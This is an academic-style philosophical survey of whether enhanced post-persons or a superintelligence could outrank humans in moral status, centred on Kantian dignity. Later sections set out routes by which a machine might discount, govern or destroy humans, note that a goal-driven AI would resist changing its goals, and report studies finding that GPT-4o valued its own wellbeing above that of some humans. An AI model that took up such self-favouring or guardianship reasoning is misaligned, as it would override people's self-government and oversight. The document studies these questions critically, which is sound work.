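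Buchanan thinks that a being either has rational capacity or lacks it, and that reasoning better does not raise the status of a being that has it. As with Rawls's range property, beings that have it can reason more or less well and still be equals. People already differ widely in how well they reason, and hardly anyone gives better reasoners a higher moral status. If technology improved someone's reasoning further, Buchanan says, the result would presumably be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". He admits that he may only be failing to imagine such a being, but he finds the idea of a higher status unconvincing until someone describes what a being would have to be able to do to get it.

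Buchanan worries more that enhanced beings might accept everyone's equal status and still shut ordinary people out. He compares enhanced beings to bridge players, as Gray (2020) explains in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*. Bridge players may leave out people who can play only Go Fish, a children's game, without thinking that those people matter less. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* points out that adults already set up political institutions that are too complicated for some cognitively disabled people and closed to children, and that most people think adults have a right to do so. Kant's account of passive citizens also combines equal dignity with this kind of exclusion. So even if Buchanan's defence shows that enhanced beings have no right to use the farmer as he uses his sheep, they might still deny him a vote.

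### The post-persons of 2145

David DeGrazia replied in 2012 by describing the kind of being that Buchanan could not imagine. He was attacking what he calls the Respect Model, a view he thinks many philosophers hold. Unlike Kant, its supporters give animals some moral status, but they allow sacrificing them when the benefits are large enough. They consider persons almost inviolable, so nobody may sacrifice one for the greater good except in an extreme emergency.

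DeGrazia's story is set in 2145, when careful genetic changes have produced a separate population within humanity. Its members typically learn ten to twelve languages, because they never lose a small child's ability to pick them up easily. An average memory among them would count as prodigious among ordinary people. They easily notice how their genes, upbringing and surroundings push them towards particular thoughts and actions, and they marvel at how regularly unenhanced philosophers and scientists deceive themselves about their motives.

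DeGrazia also makes these beings morally better. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, judge as well under stress as at leisure, and foresee the consequences of their choices far more accurately than ordinary people. Weakness of will is so rare among them that they regard it as a psychological disorder. A Kantian has to take these moral improvements most seriously, because for Kant a better memory and more languages would not raise anyone's dignity.

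The beings of 2145 do not despise ordinary humans, because they consider such contempt another group prejudice. But they disagree about how they may treat humans. Some believe that only reliable moral agents are nearly inviolable, and that humans flattered themselves by claiming this status. They would sacrifice humans whenever that produced the most good overall. Some of them would give human interests the same weight as their own and animal interests rather less, while others would put humans and animals on the same level. Of their opponents, one group argues that being a person is enough for full status, and another, citing Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, argues that all beings who can feel count equally.

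DeGrazia argues that post-persons would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals, but he does not say who is right. Anyone who ranks persons above animals should therefore be ready to accept a third level above persons. Persons would still be equal to each other, but they could no longer claim full moral status.

### Whether dogs are slightly accountable

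An obvious objection to DeGrazia is that persons and post-persons are accountable for what they do and dogs are not. He answers that accountability comes in degrees. Owners expect a well-trained dog to come when called and not to bite friends of the family. Parents expect a small child not to hit other children, long before anyone treats her as a moral agent for most purposes. Wherever we draw the line for moral agents, some beings below it will be slightly accountable. Supporters of the Respect Model think that being vastly less accountable gives a dog a lower status, and post-persons could reason the same way about humans. DeGrazia concludes that a great enough difference in degree amounts to a difference in kind.

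Buchanan replied that even the cleverest dogs entirely lack the capacity to respond to reasons. Others must reason with a being that has this capacity instead of manipulating it, they may coerce it only under special conditions, and it is often appropriate for them to hold it responsible. Buchanan cannot see how having more of the capacity, however much more, could make a comparably important difference. He would call the beings of 2145 more admirable than humans, but would not give them a higher moral status. Kant would presumably agree, at least on the reading that the capacity for morality is enough to make a being a person.

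Buchanan seems right about dogs, but the child is a harder case for him. A three-year-old who stops hitting her brother because it hurts him has responded to a reason. Over the next fifteen years she will respond to more reasons and understand them better, but she won't acquire the capacity on any particular day. Buchanan could say that she already has it, which would set the threshold very low. This would help ordinary adults in a dispute with post-persons, who could hardly claim that adults fail a test that a three-year-old passes. But post-persons could still ask why such an easy test should determine who has the highest status.

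Buchanan also poses a dilemma for DeGrazia. If more accountability always brings a higher status, there are as many statuses as degrees of accountability, and ordinary adults are unequal too. If a higher status instead begins at a second threshold, DeGrazia has to say where it is, and he does not. This is a fair complaint, even though Buchanan's own threshold is not exact either. Buchanan can at least say what a being must be able to do to reach the first threshold, and that people can tell in most cases whether a being reaches it.

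### Statuses that humans might not understand

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same capacities would not be enough to cross a second threshold. But he points out that the capacities people cite to explain their own status, such as self-consciousness, seem to have emerged from combined improvements in abilities that animals have. If enhancement went far enough, something new might emerge again.

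One of McMahan's candidates for a capacity that could give enhanced beings a higher status is free will in a strong sense, which many philosophers think humans do not have. It may be that this kind of free will is what would raise a being above animals, and that enhanced beings would have it while humans only think they do. This possibility threatens Kant's view in particular, because he traces dignity to autonomy. Kant could answer that no being could discover that humans are unfree, since nobody can observe freedom or its absence. McMahan's other candidate is the ability to experience someone else's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. A being with this ability would understand others much better, but the ability is a less convincing basis for a higher status, because people with little empathy do not have a lower status than people with a lot.

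Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, thinks it is a mistake to demand a description at all. He begins with Thomas Douglas's distinction between a strong threshold, above which no improvement in a capacity raises a being's status, and a weak threshold, above which only very large improvements could. Agar's example is a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but only a large difference would put them in different classes. In the same way, all ordinary adults could have equal status even if there were a higher status above theirs.

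Agar then explains why humans might be unable to say what qualifies a being for the higher class. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof, not just report that arithmetic is incomplete. Likewise, if post-persons owed their status to a form of practical reasoning, a human who truly understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would therefore be a post-person. So we should expect to be unable to describe the higher criterion whether or not it exists.

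Agar argues that a moral status higher than that of persons probably exists. He starts from three statuses that many philosophers already recognize: rocks have a status of zero, sheep have some status and persons have more. He thinks that practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no upper limit. Since there are three statuses in the small range of reasoning ability that humans know, it would be surprising if there were none in the vast range beyond. People who search for intelligent life on other planets generalize from a single inhabited planet, and Agar considers his own argument stronger because it starts from three cases.

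Agar's three cases, rocks, sheep and persons, are very few and don't form much of a series. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can respond to reasons. A Kantian can accept both steps and deny that any further addition would matter in the same way. Kant himself recognized only two statuses, person and thing, so he would reject even Agar's three.

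Agar also asks humans to defer to sincere beings who reason better than they do, as a moderately good student accepts a mathematician's word that 0.99 recurring equals 1. But a student can usually work through a proof of this, and the mathematician gains nothing if the student agrees. Post-persons could tell the farmer that they were justified in sacrificing him for reasons beyond his understanding, as a slave-owner could have told the people he enslaved. The farmer would have no way to check this claim, and the post-persons would benefit if he accepted it.

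### A little less and a little more

In 2017, the philosopher Stan Husi argued that even ordinary people are almost certainly not moral equals. In *Are we truly equal?*, an article from his university, UWM, he says he is "skeptical of equality" but calls the discrimination and racism of the past horrible. He accepts that everyone has certain rights, but distinguishes this from the claim that everyone has the same status.

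Husi objects to an asymmetry in the idea of a threshold. As Gray describes it, having slightly less of some capacity than the minimum needed to be a person makes an enormous difference to a being's status, but having more than the minimum, by any amount, makes none. Husi thinks that only a very strong reason could justify treating the two so differently, and he doesn't find one. He also uses Rawls's circle to argue against Rawls. Smaller circles can be drawn inside a larger one, and Husi asks why being inside one of those doesn't matter if being inside the outer circle matters so much.

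Suppose, as a made-up example, that a test of the capacity to respond to reasons gives an infant 2 points, a dog 10, an ordinary adult 100 and a post-person 1,000. Suppose also that killing one being to save another is permissible only if the second has a higher status. Real views are more complicated, but the choice between them is similar.

| Rule | Ranking | Who may die to save whom | Price of the rule |
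|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, at 50 points | Post-person and adult are equal; dog and infant are equal below them | The dog or the infant, to save the adult or the post-person | The infant has only a dog's protection; a gap of 90 points decides everything and a gap of 900 decides nothing |
| Sliding scale | Post-person, adult, dog, infant | Anyone, to save a being with a higher score | The infant may die to save the dog, and an adult with 99 points to save one with 100 |
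| Two thresholds, at 50 and 500 points | Post-person; then adult; then dog and infant as equals | The adult, to save the post-person; the dog or the infant, to save either of them | The adult loses protection against post-persons, the infant still has only a dog's, and both lines need a defence |

The single threshold is the only one of these rules that protects the adult from the post-person, but Husi's complaint also fits it best. The adult's score is ten times the dog's, and the post-person's is ten times the adult's, so the adult can't say that only his superiority to the dog is large enough to count.

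All three rules treat the infant badly. A Kantian could avoid this by giving her the adult's 100 points on the basis of her predispositions or her whole life, as Kain and Korsgaard would. But if potential counts, an adult who could become a post-person through enhancement might claim 1,000 points. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, rejects this claim because children normally grow into adults, whereas an adult would become a post-person only if someone intervened. He compares the adult to an animal that scientists could raise to a higher status by adding human cells. Nobody gives the animal that status in advance. The distinction is plausible, but it would also discount the potential of some children. A baby born without a working thyroid gland will have a severe intellectual disability unless she gets hormone treatment, and nobody thinks her potential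 counts for less because it depends on a doctor.

Husi's asymmetry is less strange if being an end in itself is a standing like the right to vote, as Korsgaard suggests, because nobody gets extra votes for being well past the voting age. But this doesn't answer Husi completely. Legislators choose a voting age because they need a line somewhere, and they could have chosen another. A Kantian can't say this about the line between persons and things, because she thinks people have to discover who is a person.

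Other philosophers have raised similar objections without discussing enhancement. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, argues that any line based on mental capacity is arbitrary, and that it attaches a momentous difference in status to an insignificant difference between two beings. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, rejects the defence that differences above the threshold are mere contingencies, which cannot affect anyone's status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* offers a compromise in which crossing a threshold changes a being's status moderately instead of radically. This makes the exact position of the line less arbitrary. It would also narrow the gap in status between the farmer and his sheep, which Kant thought was as wide as possible.

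### Whether respect requires a higher rank

DeGrazia argued that people who hold the Respect Model should be open to a status above that of persons. Terrill goes further and argues that their principles commit them to accepting one. On the Respect Model, a being's status depends on its cognitive capacities, and everyone must respect a being according to its status. So if post-persons exist, refusing them a higher status would deny them the respect they deserve. Terrill compares this to treating a brilliant mathematician as if she did not know basic arithmetic.

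Terrill's version keeps a single threshold for full moral status. He accepts for the sake of argument that nothing can rank above full status, and concludes that humans would drop to the partial status people now give to animals. In the made-up example, the threshold would move from 50 points to 500, so the adult would fall below it along with the dog and the infant.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because Terrill defines post-persons as beings with a higher status than persons, so it follows trivially that any such beings would outrank humans. Buchanan doubts that any enhancement, however radical, could produce such a being, and the definition gives him no reason to change his mind. The example of the mathematician doesn't support the argument either. Explaining fractions to her would be insulting, but she has no stronger right to life than her students. Someone could likewise respect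 the abilities of enhanced beings without granting them a higher status, by asking for their advice and letting them teach at the best universities.

### Immunity from permissible harm

McMahan treats moral status as a degree of protection against being sacrificed. He says most people would allow the killing of one innocent person if nothing else could save enough others, and he supposes for the sake of argument that a thousand is enough. If post-persons had a higher status than humans, it might be permissible to kill one human to save 900 post-persons, but to kill one post-person only to save 2,000 humans. Humans would then keep nearly all the protection they have now, and it would still be wrong to use them for small benefits.

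Agar expects a much larger loss. The known differences in status are large, and humans take advantage of them even outside emergencies. They eat sheep because they like the taste, and they give monkeys diseases to study treatments. Post-persons might likewise want humans for medical research, since humans would be their closest relatives. Agar assumes that post-persons would be perfectly just and use humans only in ways that morality allowed. In his view, humans could then complain only about the people who had chosen to create post-persons.

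This prediction depends on why it is wrong to experiment on people for the benefit of others. One explanation is that people are capable of practical reason, which would still be true after post-persons arrived. Agar prefers the explanation that people have the highest status of anyone involved, which would no longer be true. He points out that people feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys for the sake of humans. But carrots and monkeys also lack practical reason, at least in Kant's sense, so these examples fit the first explanation equally well. There is no known case of sacrificing beings who can respond to reasons for the benefit of beings who do it better, except for cases such as slavery, which Agar would not want to cite. Kant accepted the first explanation, since he thought that dignity does not depend on comparisons.

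Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but does not accept that creating them would be wrong. He calls the loss a meta-harm, which means becoming more liable to permissible harm. Someone could suffer it without anyone touching him, much as a tenant loses something when her landlord gains the right to evict her at a day's notice. Douglas thinks benefits might make up for this loss, while Agar assumes they would not, because animals have suffered from sharing the world with humans. But humans often mistreat animals, and Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone, so Douglas says the right comparison is a world where humans treat animals only as they should. It is much less clear that animals would be worse off in that world than in one without humans.

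Douglas thinks that even if ordinary people lost overall, the value of post-persons' lives might outweigh the loss. He imagines a godlike observer who can add humans to a world that contains only animals. The animals would suffer as a result, but it is not obvious that the observer should refrain. As Clarke and Savulescu (2021) report in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Ingmar Persson similarly accuses Agar of favouring his own kind. Agar replies that justice puts the worst-off first, and that in a mixed society the worst-off would be the unenhanced. This reply is reasonable but fits badly with his view that once post-persons existed, their needs would rightly come before those of humans.

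Clarke and Savulescu add that humans might have to defer to enhanced beings without knowing whether those beings have a higher status. Suppose a rescuer can save a human or an enhanced being, but not both. If the two are equal, she may save either, and if the enhanced being ranks higher, she must save it. So by saving the enhanced being she avoids any risk of acting wrongly. Guyer's wager has the same form, but he used uncertainty to protect beings who might be persons, whereas this argument uses it against humans, who certainly are persons. The rescuer could object that status is seldom the only relevant consideration. She may be allowed to favour her own group, as Clarke and Savulescu acknowledge in a note. Always saving the enhanced would also have much the same effect as giving them a higher status.

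### Comparing interests instead of ranks

Gray agrees that capacities affect status but thinks enhancement would lower it, because he argues that more vulnerable beings have higher status. Doctors already use electrodes in the brain to treat depression, and researchers can control particular brain cells in mice with light. Gray expects enhanced beings to use later versions of these techniques to choose their moods and dampen their pain. Ordinary people would then be more vulnerable and so would outrank them. This would reassure the farmer, but a woman who learned to master her fear through years of meditation would apparently lose status too, which seems an unwelcome result.

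DeGrazia tentatively prefers what he calls the Interests Model, on which every being that can feel has equal moral status. On this model, we should still treat beings differently when their interests and abilities differ. He likes it partly because it explains directly why cruelty to animals is wrong and doesn't give infants a lower status than adults. He also counts it as an advantage that post-persons would not outrank persons.

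DeGrazia argues that treating beings differently doesn't always mean giving them different moral status. In a well-known case, four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Nearly everyone would sacrifice the dog. DeGrazia can explain this without ranking the dog lower, because a person loses more by dying than a dog does. He explains paternalism similarly. He may drag his dog to the vet or stop his young daughter from drinking alcohol, but doing the same to a competent adult would raise a serious moral problem. The difference between the daughter and the adult is that she is less able to decide for herself, not that she has a lower status.

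Douglas points out that the Interests Model would not necessarily leave ordinary people better off. Enhanced beings would probably have more interests than humans, and stronger ones, so others would owe them more even if everyone had equal moral status. Hospitals might rightly deny humans basic treatment to give enhanced beings more sophisticated care. Douglas is sympathetic to the model, but he does not think it counts in its favour that humans would keep their moral status. The fact that people would naturally like this to be true is not evidence that it is.

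DeGrazia's own examples support Douglas's point. If the lifeboat held four enhanced beings and the farmer, and each of them could expect several centuries of a richer life than his, the reasoning for throwing the dog overboard would apply to the farmer. Enhanced beings who found his decisions as poor as a child's might also take him to the doctor against his will. They could do either without claiming a higher status. But his pain and his sheep's pain would count as much as equal pain of theirs.

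## Whether a superintelligence could discount humans on Kantian grounds

DeGrazia's post-persons are fictional, but machines already reason better than people in some fields. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), by the AI company Anthropic, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long the logic problem 3-SAT takes to solve. One of the company's models found the core of the algorithm without human help. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Such a machine might ask whether the farmer's reason for ranking himself above his sheep also ranks the machine above the farmer.

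### Earlier versions of the argument

*The Evil AI Overlord List* (Armstrong, 2012) gives joking advice to an AI bent on destroying humanity. In the comments on the forum LessWrong, one reader presumed that any superintelligence would see an enormous moral difference between killing a human and killing domesticated animals. Another hoped that it would not, arguing that the main case for that difference rests on cognitive capacity, so a superintelligence that took it seriously could put its own preferences above those of humans and claim the moral high ground.

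A third reader thought it would be hard to construct an ethical system that gave no weight to cognitive capacity. The reply was that someone who believed in souls might construct one by caring only whether a being has a soul. Kant's position is somewhere between these two, because he thinks rational capacity makes a being a person but denies that having more of it raises a person's worth.

In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse (2018) observes that human rights presuppose that humans rank above other forms of life, and that machines with superior intellects, and perhaps superior morals, would call this into question. He then sketches a Kantian argument, much like Korsgaard's, that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing every rational being. If the argument works, Risse says, humans would arguably be rational enough for it to apply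 to them, and a superintelligence might even set them a moral example. But he notes that many clever philosophers reject the argument, and he doesn't claim to know what a superintelligence would make of it.

Risse does not say why humans would be rational *enough*, which is the point a machine that wanted to exclude them would dispute. He also considers a less demanding hope, based on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that morality consists partly in responding appropriately to whatever has value. On this view, a superintelligence might respect the human brain's astounding abilities. But Risse adds that animals have remarkable abilities too, and that people have seldom respected those.

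In *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019), Risse and Steven Livingston ask what superintelligent machines would owe humans and what humans would owe them. In *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism* (2019), Risse expects that people will need to recognize more kinds of moral status than they do now, and thinks some machines might deserve the protection of human rights. He says we are "rather clueless" about how a superintelligence would think about morality.

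*Superhuman Moral Standing*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes three ways a machine could come to outrank humans. It could have far more of something that already matters, such as pleasure or reason. It could have a capacity that humans cannot even conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might split into a hundred copies and later merge again, and the rule that each person counts equally leaves unclear whether it should then count once or a hundred times.

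Kant's idea of dignity partly answers the puzzle about copies. Dignity is a worth that has no equivalent, so it can't be added up, and a hundred persons have no more right than one to use the farmer merely as a means. The puzzle is harder to answer for votes and shared resources. If each copy is a person with a vote, the machine could outvote a village without denying that the villagers are its equals.

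### Whether the machine would be a person

On Kant's account, being very good at 3-SAT would not give a machine dignity, because it is a skill and skills have only a market price. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) thinks that machines cannot have what dignity requires. Engineers can program an autonomous machine to do what is right, but not to choose freely to do it because it is right. On this view, the machine always acts on whichever incentives best satisfy its performance measures.

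If this is true of every machine, a superintelligence would resemble the clever being without a moral law in Kant's footnote in the *Religion*. The farmer would outrank the superintelligence if a person must have personality, but it could be his equal if humanity in the moral sense is enough.

But Wright's claim is stronger than the evidence allows. Nobody can observe freedom in a human being either, and Risse finds nothing in the main theories of mind that rules machines out. For example, if souls exist and a carbon-based body can host one, it is hard to see why a silicon body could not.

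Suppose, then, that the superintelligence is a person and tries to act on Kantian principles. It could still give humans a lower standing in any of four ways:

- It could grade persons by how well they reason.
- It could set a threshold for full status that humans do not reach.
- It could accept Kant's threshold and judge that humans fall short of it.
- It could grant that humans are persons but govern them as minors.

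### Grading persons by reason

Kant's account of dignity doesn't grade beings by how much reason they have, and in 1786 he stated that humans are the equals of far more gifted beings. A superintelligence would therefore contradict Kant if it argued that, because having reason gives a being worth, having a thousand times as much must give it more. Schwitzgebel also remarks that grading by reason is not Kant's view, and adds that people don't normally think a more rational neighbour deserves greater moral consideration.

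Ranking beings by moral reason instead of cleverness would not justify a superintelligence in discounting humans, because Kant holds that not even God may use human beings merely as means.

Schwitzgebel mentions the subtler possibility that a being could formally have equal status but deserve more weight in practice. A Kantian has to take this seriously, because the Formula of Humanity also requires people to further one another's ends. A superintelligence might have millions of projects, while the farmer has a barn to repair and a daughter to bring up. If he had to help with every worthwhile project, he would have no time left for his own. Kant prevents this by leaving people some latitude in whom they help and how much. He also denies that anyone must sacrifice their own true needs to promote the happiness of others (6:393). The superintelligence could therefore ask the farmer for help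 now and then, but it could not require him to devote his life to its projects.

### Raising the threshold

A superintelligence could agree with Kant that all persons are equal but insist that the threshold for personhood is higher than he thought. It might require a standard of moral reliability, or a capacity that humans cannot conceive of. This also contradicts Kant's text, since the first human beings in his 1786 essay qualified as persons with only an obscure thought of their equality.

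A superintelligence would have a stronger Kantian case for discounting humans on Dean's reading, which reserves the status of an end in itself for beings with a good will. A machine that never acted wrongly could claim that only it clearly qualified. This is another reason to prefer the reading on which the capacity for morality is enough.

Quoting Kant would not satisfy a machine that asked why the line should be where he put it. Schwitzgebel offers some help with the possibility that the machine has a morally relevant capacity humans cannot conceive of. Someone who thinks that moral standing depends on one thing can insist that nothing else counts, but someone who thinks it has several grounds has no clear reason to believe that humans possess them all. Kant belongs to the first group, while Korsgaard, who recognizes separate claims for persons and for animal nature, seems closer to the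 second. Her view could allow the machine an extra claim, but that would not by itself cancel anyone else's claims, so the farmer's pain would still matter for the same reason as before.

### Judging that humans fall short

A more dangerous superintelligence would accept Kant's principle that everyone capable of morality is an end in itself, but conclude from studying human beings that they are not capable of it. It might argue that people break their resolutions within days, that their moral convictions mostly follow those of their parents, and that they usually make up the reasons for their actions afterwards.

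The Formula of Humanity does not prevent a superintelligence from discounting humans, because the formula does not specify which beings it covers. Kant's record on race shows that this danger is real. Whether or not he counted non-white people as persons, his principle did not stop him from telling students that some people were created for work on sugar islands.

A superintelligence would presumably have better evidence about humans than Kant had about Africa, which he knew only from books. If it were honest, that evidence should lead it to count the farmer as a person, since he can consider whether an impulse is a good reason to act. But Kant was among the best reasoners of his century and still relied on Tobin's defence of slavery. His reasoning ability did not make him careful with evidence when he had a theory to protect. The superintelligence would also stand to gain from its verdict.

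A Kantian machine should also hesitate to discount humans because it could not observe that they lack freedom, only that they keep their resolutions badly. Under Guyer's wager, it should then treat them as persons in case they are free. The farmer can use this reply only if he can explain why the same wager doesn't require him to treat his sheep as persons.

If a superintelligence wrongly decided that humans could not reason and were therefore things, Kant's own theory would protect them only through the indirect duties he thought we have regarding animals, which do not forbid painless killing. Only a revised Kantianism, such as Korsgaard's, would protect them further. She holds that a being that can suffer is an end in itself whether or not it can reason, so the machine would also have to be wrong about human pain before it could use people as it liked.

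### Governing persons as minors

A superintelligence could also accept that humans are persons and still make their decisions for them. Parents do this with children, and Kant never suggests that a child has less dignity for being under its parents' authority.

Wright describes how a helpful machine might arrive at this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building AI that pursues human objectives but stays uncertain about what they are, so that it has a reason to ask before acting. It would learn those objectives from what people say and do, and understand them as preferences about how their whole lives should go. Wright asks how such a machine would respond to a patient who refuses needed treatment because she fears the pain. It might infer that she really wants the treatment and force or manipulate her into it. If she strongly objected to manipulation, it would at best treat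 her like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian machine would first respect her refusal, then try to help her with the fear.

A machine of Russell's kind might avoid the objection if it asked the patient and learned that making her own decisions mattered more to her than her health. But it would then respect her choice because she preferred to decide for herself, while Wright thinks it should respect the choice because it is hers.

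Kant's text mostly supports Wright. His 1793 essay on theory and practice says that a government that treated its subjects as children, unable to tell what is good for them, would be the greatest despotism imaginable (8:290–291). Yet he permanently excluded women from lawmaking, and he told students that India would be happier under a European ruler. He rejected guardianship for adults who can direct their own lives but accepted it for those he thought could not. A superintelligence could adopt the same view and judge that no human can direct their own life.

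To discount humans fairly, a superintelligence would have to show that they fail at running their own lives, not just that it would do better. An accountant manages money better than most of her neighbours, but this gives her no right to take over their bank accounts. But what people need in order to run their lives depends on the society they live in. If machines rebuilt the economy so that an ordinary lease ran to a million interlocking clauses, adults who manage well today would no longer understand what they were signing. Kant forbids settlers to exploit the ignorance of the people with whom they make contracts (6:353). A superintelligence that applied this rule strictly might conclude that it could make contracts with humans only through a guardian.

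It could instead write shorter leases. A revised Kantianism could require this by holding that persons have a right to govern themselves even when they do it badly, and therefore a right to institutions they can understand. Kant's own writings do not clearly contain that right. Of the four ways to lower human standing, guardianship is the one his writings rule out least clearly, since a machine could practise it while sincerely affirming that every human being has a worth beyond price.

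### What humans could say in reply

If Buchanan is right that persons are beings who can be accountable for reasons, humans and a superintelligence can hold one another to account. Suppose it promises a farmer water for the summer and then diverts the river to cool its computers. He can't check its calculations about the river, but he can remind it of the promise. It can apologize, or explain that a town downstream was on fire, and he can judge whether that is a good excuse. When it offers him an excuse, it treats him as someone who can assess one, which is not how he treats his sheep.

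The machine could refuse to explain itself, or choose its words only for their effect on him, as he does when he whistles to his dog. Neither would show that he lacks standing. A patient who knows no pharmacology may still demand to know why a surgeon removed her kidney, and her right to an answer does not depend on whether the surgeon is willing to give one or how much of it she understands. The conversation is also evidence against any claim that humans cannot respond to reasons. It is much weaker evidence against guardianship, because good parents explain themselves to their children too.

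Abraham Lincoln used a different argument against slavery in *Notes Regarding Slavery*, a fragment that his editors tentatively date to July 1854. He imagines that A claims a right to enslave B and asks on what ground. If the ground is colour, A must be a slave to the first man he meets with fairer skin. If it is intellect, A must be a slave to the first man he meets "with an intellect superior to" his own. If it is interest, anyone who can make it his interest to enslave A has the right to do so.

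This leads to a regress when applied to machines. A superintelligence that rules humans because its intellect is superior must submit to the next machine that surpasses it. It might well meet such a machine, because it could build one itself. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965, in a passage that Müller and Cannon quote, that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

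But a machine that expected no superior would have little to fear from Lincoln's argument. It might be the first of its kind and able to stop anyone from building another. One can reply that the argument is about what the rule implies, and that the machine would still be endorsing a rule that would make it a slave if a superior ever appeared. This reply works against a machine that would object to being enslaved, but one that would willingly obey a superior could accept the implication and remain consistent.

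The argument also works only against the view that moral status rises with rational capacity. A machine could instead believe in a higher threshold, so that beings above it may use those below it but nobody may use anyone above it. The machine would then owe no obedience to a still greater intellect. A farmer can hardly object to the form of this answer, because he reasons the same way when he uses sheep but denies that more intelligent beings may use him.

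Some readers of *The Evil AI Overlord List* discussed a prudential argument related to the regress. A machine that destroyed humanity might later meet an alien superintelligence, which would distrust it for having done so. Sparing people would require a sacrifice, so it would be a credible sign that the machine respected intelligent life. Another reader called this wishful thinking. A third pointed out that the aliens might equally distrust humans for breeding animals to be unafraid of them and then eating them, and a fourth that they might hate us for failing to wipe out carnivores. The last two comments identify the argument's main weakness, which is that the machine can't tell which conduct would earn the alien superintelligence's trust without knowing what it values.

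### Whether it would care

All these replies assume that the machine is moved by Kantian reasons, and intelligence may not guarantee that. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it morally ought to do. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to act on the answer. It would also have a reason not to change its goal, since doing so would normally lead to fewer paperclips. In a summary of his article, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win and so has a reason to keep wanting it, since he might otherwise join the other side.

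Müller and Cannon doubt that a general intelligence would be so rigid. They point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, and ask what would prevent a much more intelligent being from doing the same. Dung answers that it could reflect but might not want to. He seems right that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give a machine a motive to do so, though this leaves open how often advanced machines would have such a motive.

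Even a machine that let reason shape its values might not care about people. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* suggests that if the values of rational beings converge, as Kantians think, they might converge on some cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant. Kant had a different convergence in mind, because he thinks reason discovers a law that requires treating every rational being as an end. The suggestion is a real worry for anyone who holds that reason fixes values but has not yet argued for which ones.

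### How language models rank beings by capacity

Researchers have begun to test whom existing AI models would save. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models six dilemmas in which two individuals had a deadly illness and there was medicine for only one. Each individual was a human or a chimpanzee with high or low cognitive capacity, and all were described as having the same capacity to suffer. The models answered on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant that saving either would be equally right. The researchers sampled each answer 50 times and compared the results with the answers of 296 Americans in an earlier study.

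| Choice | American participants | Seven language models |
|---|---|---|
| Human or chimpanzee of equal capacity | Favoured the human | All chose the midpoint |
| Less capable human or more capable chimpanzee | Favoured the human | Five favoured the chimpanzee; two chose the midpoint |
| More capable human or less capable chimpanzee | Favoured the human | Six favoured the human |
| More capable or less capable human | Leaned weakly towards the more capable | Nearly all clearly favoured the more capable |

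In a separate set of dilemmas about sinking boats, the models nearly always chose to save one human rather than as many as a hundred dogs or pigs. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to cognitive capacity than to species, and favour humans over animals mainly because humans usually have more of it.

For a Kantian, the comparison between two humans is the most worrying, because a threshold is supposed to prevent such rankings among those who reach it. But a model can choose whom to rescue without ranking the patients' moral status. It might give the medicine to the more capable patient on the grounds that she has more to lose by dying, which DeGrazia's Interests Model allows between equals. The dilemmas also drew attention to cognitive capacity, and the researchers don't know whether the models would have favoured a plainly irrelevant feature if that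 had been emphasized instead. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. None of the dilemmas included a being more capable than humans, so they do not test the discounting argument directly. A seventh dilemma, in which a superintelligence and an ordinary adult compete for the same electricity, would test it more directly.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, examined how AI models value humans relative to AI. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted a scale of value to the choices and calculated how much of one good a model would trade for another. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of an average middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. Cognitive capacity probably does not explain this apparent discounting, because the same model valued lives in Pakistan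 above lives in China, and those well above lives in the United States, an order with no evident connection to reasoning ability.

Later work casts doubt on how much such choices reveal about conduct. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models and four subjects, including animals and countries. The fitted scales predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for checking, so the stated preferences were consistent, but the study found a gap between them and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the stated ones did. A model that says it would save the cleverer patient might therefore act differently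 if it were allocating the medicine.
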